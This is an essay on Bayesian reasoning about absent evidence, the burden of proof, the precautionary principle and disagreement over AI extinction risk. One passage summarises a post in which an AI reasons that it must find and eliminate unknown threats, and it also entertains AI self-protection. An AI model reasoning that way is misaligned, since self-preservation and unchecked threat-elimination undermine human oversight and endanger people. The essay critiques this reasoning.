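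Their account uses two properties of a test. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it finds a toxic effect if the drug is toxic. Its *specificity* is the probability that it finds none if the drug is safe. If *h* is the agent's starting credence that the drug is toxic, *n* is the sensitivity and *l* is the specificity, Bayes' theorem gives

P(safe | nothing found) = *l*(1 − *h*) / (*l*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *n*)*h*)

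and

P(toxic | effect found) = *nh* / (*nh* + (1 − *l*)(1 − *h*)).

Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the drug is toxic:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Credence that it is safe if the test finds nothing | Credence that it is toxic if the test finds an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Finding an effect is stronger evidence than finding nothing with the less sensitive test, but weaker evidence with the more sensitive one. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, say that many clinical and psychological tests resemble the less sensitive test, which gives people a good reason to find positive evidence more convincing in general.

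Many weak searches can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose each study has only a 10% chance of revealing that a toxic drug is toxic, and never raises a false alarm. One study that finds nothing lowers the agent's credence in toxicity from 50% to about 47%. If 50 independent studies find nothing, the credence falls to about 0.5%, because a toxic drug would pass all of them with a probability of only 0.9^50, or about 0.005. But if all 50 studies last a month and the drug causes harm only after ten years, none of them could detect the harm, so their results should not lower the credence at all.

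Oaksford and Hahn tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. Participants read dialogues in which one character tries to convince another of a claim, such as that a drug has no side effects. According to Hahn and colleagues' summary, participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones and 50 studies more convincing than one. They also expected a character who already leaned towards the conclusion to end up more convinced. These results fit the Bayesian account, but they don't show that people calculate anything, since someone who had never heard of Bayes would also trust 50 studies more than one.

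The experiment had only two topics, so Hahn and colleagues ran another with four, including privatised transport and cloning. They asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate how convinced a character should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 5.58 when the evidence came from a more reliable source (in the transport dialogue, a research body) and 3.21 when it came from a less reliable one (interviews with passers-by). Whether the argument was positive or negative made much less difference, with averages of 4.53 and 4.27.

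These arguments still differ from the one about ghosts. A failure to find side effects supports the claim that there are none, whereas the ghost argument uses a failure to disprove ghosts to support the claim that they exist. Lučiūnas's argument has the same form as the ghost argument. Hahn and colleagues show that this form can also be reasonable. In their example, the organiser of an office picnic tells you that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is no evidence that he is coming if nobody has replied yet, but it shows that he is if everybody has.

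The picnic can also be put into numbers. Suppose you start with a credence of 0.5 that Smith is coming, and people who aren't coming have told the organiser so with probability *r*. Since Smith hasn't, your credence should rise to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

This is 0.5 when *r* is 0, about 0.91 when *r* is 0.9, and 1 when *r* is 1.

In a further experiment, 72 students rated arguments based on a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. For the library, they rated the argument that a book was there because the catalogue didn't list it as missing (6.16 on average) as stronger than the argument that it was missing because the catalogue didn't list it as there (4.0). This makes sense if people expect a catalogue to record missing books.

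Lučiūnas uses *r* for the probability that someone would have disproved the existence of an infinite outcome if no such outcome existed. If the outcome could be anywhere in the universe and take any form, *r* is close to zero. The lack of a disproof then does not raise the agent's credence that it exists.

### Claims that predict nothing

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that failing to find evidence for a claim counts against it whenever someone has looked for evidence that would be more likely to turn up if the claim were true. A person who looks for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin and finds none has some evidence that no bear has visited. Stephens therefore considers the common saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" false in such cases, and quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, using it in 2002 about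 the failure of inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

If the person doesn't look, seeing no tracks is equally likely whether or not a bear came, so it isn't evidence either way. The same is true if the person looks but is staying with a friend who always covers up bear tracks. Stephens also warns that his argument doesn't determine how much the agent's credence should fall, or whether it should end up low.

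Telescopes would not show Russell's teapot whether or not it existed, so failing to see it leaves its probability unchanged. In the same way, finding no tracks is not evidence against the bear if the friend always covers them.

Neither formula for the drug can be used for a florp, because each would need the probability of a test result if there were a florp, and nobody can supply that. Oaksford and Hahn's account therefore applies only after someone has met the burden of defining the term.

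One participant in the discussions with Lučiūnas said that people almost always have some evidence about a hypothesis if they have a reason to consider it. The participant also thought that the starting probability matters little, because an agent that keeps updating will approach the right answer. This is good advice for the drug and bear examples, but it doesn't help with the teapot, because no telescope observation will ever correct a bad starting probability, or with X if the informant can't say what finding it would involve.

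Hahn and colleagues conclude that accusing the ghost argument of "shifting the burden of proof" labels it as bad without explaining why. They think it is bad because our tests are poor at detecting ghosts and ghosts were unlikely to begin with. They are right about claims that people understand. But we can judge how well a test detects ghosts only because we know roughly what a ghost is, so their account doesn't replace the burden of definition.

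### When the stakes are high

A person may have to act before anyone has settled what is true. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M not to. M will invest only if someone convinces M that the property is profitable. If nobody says anything, M keeps the money, which is what B wanted. A therefore has the burden, which Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion. But B still runs some risk, because a weak argument might be enough to convince M.

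The informant is in A's position when she wants the agent to leave its task and look for X. If she says nothing useful, the agent carries on with the task. Lučiūnas could object that the task has no special status and needs a justification too. He would be right under the expected-value rule, because an agent with a probability and a value for each option compares them directly. The default matters more when the agent has only ranges for these numbers, since the maximality rule may then allow both options.

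Hahn and Oaksford have also objected that writers on argument borrowed the burden of proof from law too hastily. A court has to reach a decision, whereas people in a discussion may only want to raise or lower a degree of belief. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* defends the borrowing, arguing that trials and everyday arguments have a similar structure. Both sides seem partly right. Someone who only wants a degree of belief in ghosts doesn't need a threshold, but M does, because M has to decide whether to invest or, if a partial investment is possible, how much.

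Legal thresholds depend on the cost of mistakes. Suppose convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If *p* is the probability of guilt, a court should convict only if

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 10,

which means that *p* must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. In many civil cases, a mistake is about equally bad either way, so the threshold is 1/2. This roughly matches the usual standards, which are proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials and a preponderance of the evidence in most civil ones.

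Higher stakes strengthen the case for acting without making the underlying claim more likely. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006), Hahn and Oaksford compare two arguments against legalising cannabis, one that it will increase heroin use and one that it will lead people to listen to more reggae. Even if both effects are equally likely, the first argument is much stronger because an increase in heroin use would be a worse outcome.

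The same reasoning applies to safety rules. *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance*, a teaching text, says that when people's safety is at stake, the burden is usually on those who claim something is safe, because too much care does less damage than too little. The drug example shows how large this burden can be. Suppose that releasing a safe drug is worth 1 and releasing a toxic one is worth −20. The regulator should release the drug only if the probability that it is toxic is below 1/21. Starting from 50%, it takes 29 of the weak studies, all finding no sign of toxicity, to get below that threshold. If releasing a toxic drug is worth −1,000, it takes 66.

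Many environmental agreements contain a *precautionary principle*. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A much stronger version would ban an activity until its supporters show it is safe.

According to the teaching text, a demand for proof of safety can be unreasonable. If people have used a medicine for only ten years, nobody can show conclusively that it has no effects after thirty. An opponent who insisted on such proof could block any new medicine. A deeper problem with the strong version is that refusing to act can also be dangerous. If the safe drug would save many lives and is worth 10 instead of 1, and the toxic drug is still worth −20, the regulator needs only 7 clear studies before releasing the drug. Someone who wanted to release it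 even earlier could also appeal to precaution, on behalf of the patients who will die without it.

*AGI is impossible to control* covers the danger of unknown threats but not the downsides of looking for them. In the post, an AI reasons that there may be threats it is unaware of, and that it must therefore find and eliminate threats. A commenter, Kristijonas Cyras, replied that the last step doesn't follow. He is right, because looking for threats uses resources and can create new dangers, which the AI would have to weigh against the threats it expects to find. A weaker conclusion, that the AI has some reason to protect itself if its goal depends on its survival, would be much easier to defend.

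The agent can't use precaution to decide whether to search for outcome X either, because the agent doesn't know if the search is more likely to lead to something wonderful or to a disaster.

### The burden of proof over AI risk

People who disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe often put the burden of proof on each other. Some think AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe. Others think anyone who predicts a catastrophe should first give strong evidence, since the prediction usually depends on several disputed claims. One such claim is that AI systems will improve themselves extremely fast. Sceptics doubt this because in many fields each new advance takes more effort than the last.

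Sceptics also distrust numerical estimates of the risk, because nobody has records of earlier civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves. In informal conversations, people who work on AI safety have put the probability of human extinction within ten years at 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes at 99%. These people are not a neutral sample, because someone who thinks the risk is high is more likely to take a job reducing it.

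This is a good reason not to treat any single figure as exact, but it doesn't justify acting as if the risk were zero. Suppose reasonable estimates range from 1% to 50%. A precaution that is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1% is worthwhile across the whole range, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision to take it. Supporters of a much more expensive precaution that is worthwhile only above 20% need to narrow the range. How much supporters have to prove therefore depends on the proposed measure as well as on the danger.

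Critics sometimes call concern about AI a Pascal's wager. A common reply is that the case doesn't depend on a tiny probability. A 1% chance is about the chance that a randomly chosen person has red hair, and nobody thinks it is fanatical to take a 1% chance seriously. If a government lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, it would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. This calculation doesn't count future generations or rely on astronomically large values.

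The critics' best answer is that the case for reducing extinction risk may still depend on a tiny probability. Some people argue that reducing this risk matters more than almost anything else because the future could contain septillions of people, but such a future may be very unlikely. A high risk of extinction soon makes it even less likely. A single 10% risk has only a small effect, since it leaves 90% of the original probability. If every century carried that risk, humanity would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving 100 centuries.

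The effect of one person's choice can also be tiny. A donor who lowers the risk by one in 10 trillion saves an average of 0.0008 lives among people alive now. If a septillion future lives are also at stake, the average is 100 billion. The usual objections to Pascal's mugger apply to the donor's argument but not to the government's. The reply to the critics is therefore convincing for large measures that can be justified by the interests of people already alive.

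One person who thought the burden of proof should fall on those who claim AI will be safe compared the question to guessing what a distant planet looks like. Nobody has seen its surface, but people can be confident that it doesn't match a particular map of the Earth, because that map is only one of a vast number of possible surfaces. He thought people should likewise doubt that AI will be fine by default, because most possible goals would lead to disaster. His opponent replied that nobody understands the range of possible goals well enough to say this, and that he had assumed from the start that AI systems will have unlimited, large-scale goals.

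The opponent's reply is strong. People know something about how planets form, and almost any reasonable way of counting surfaces makes an exact copy of the Earth's continents unlikely. Goals are more like Bertrand's chords, since the share of dangerous ones depends on how someone counts them. Developers also don't pick goals at random. But the reply weakens only this argument for the burden of proof. A person could still ask developers for evidence because their mistakes could do great harm, as a regulator does with a drug company. The defender welcomed a shift from arguing about the burden to better understanding how such systems work.

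Some other industries put the burden of proof on the operator. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough. AI developers could do the same. A developer can list particular dangers and conditions of use, give evidence of safety for each, and say what would make it stop. It can't show that a system will never do any harm, just as a drug company can't rule out every effect that might appear after thirty years. A test that would miss the danger provides very little evidence of safety, even if the developer repeats it many times.

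### Which outcomes are clear enough to argue about

Some claims in this debate would leave Howard's clairvoyant with very little to ask, and others would leave her with a great deal:

| Claim | What the clairvoyant would ask |
|---|---|
| Every human being will be dead by the end of 2040 | Almost nothing |
| AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2040 | Does it count if people use AI to design a weapon? |
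| Humans will lose control of AI | Which humans, which systems, and how much control? |
| AI will improve itself extremely fast | At which tasks, and over what period? |
| AI will be fine by default | Fine for whom, and what would developers do "by default"? |
| There are threats nobody has thought of | Threats to whom, and how serious? |
| An outcome with infinite utility exists | Whose utility, and under which theory? |

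Human extinction is clear enough to have a probability, even if people disagree widely about the number. Comparing it to a florp would therefore be a mistake, and a sceptic who rejects the prediction has to argue about evidence or costs. The claim about unconceived threats is clear enough once someone answers the questions about it, but it works like a catch-all, so it doesn't identify a particular danger to prepare for.

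"AI will be fine by default" is much less clear, although the two people in the planet discussion were arguing over who had to prove it. Someone who expects mass unemployment but no extinction could agree or disagree with it. Before asking who has to prove it, the two people could each give a probability for extinction by 2040 and for a few other outcomes the clairvoyant could check, then see how far apart their probabilities are.
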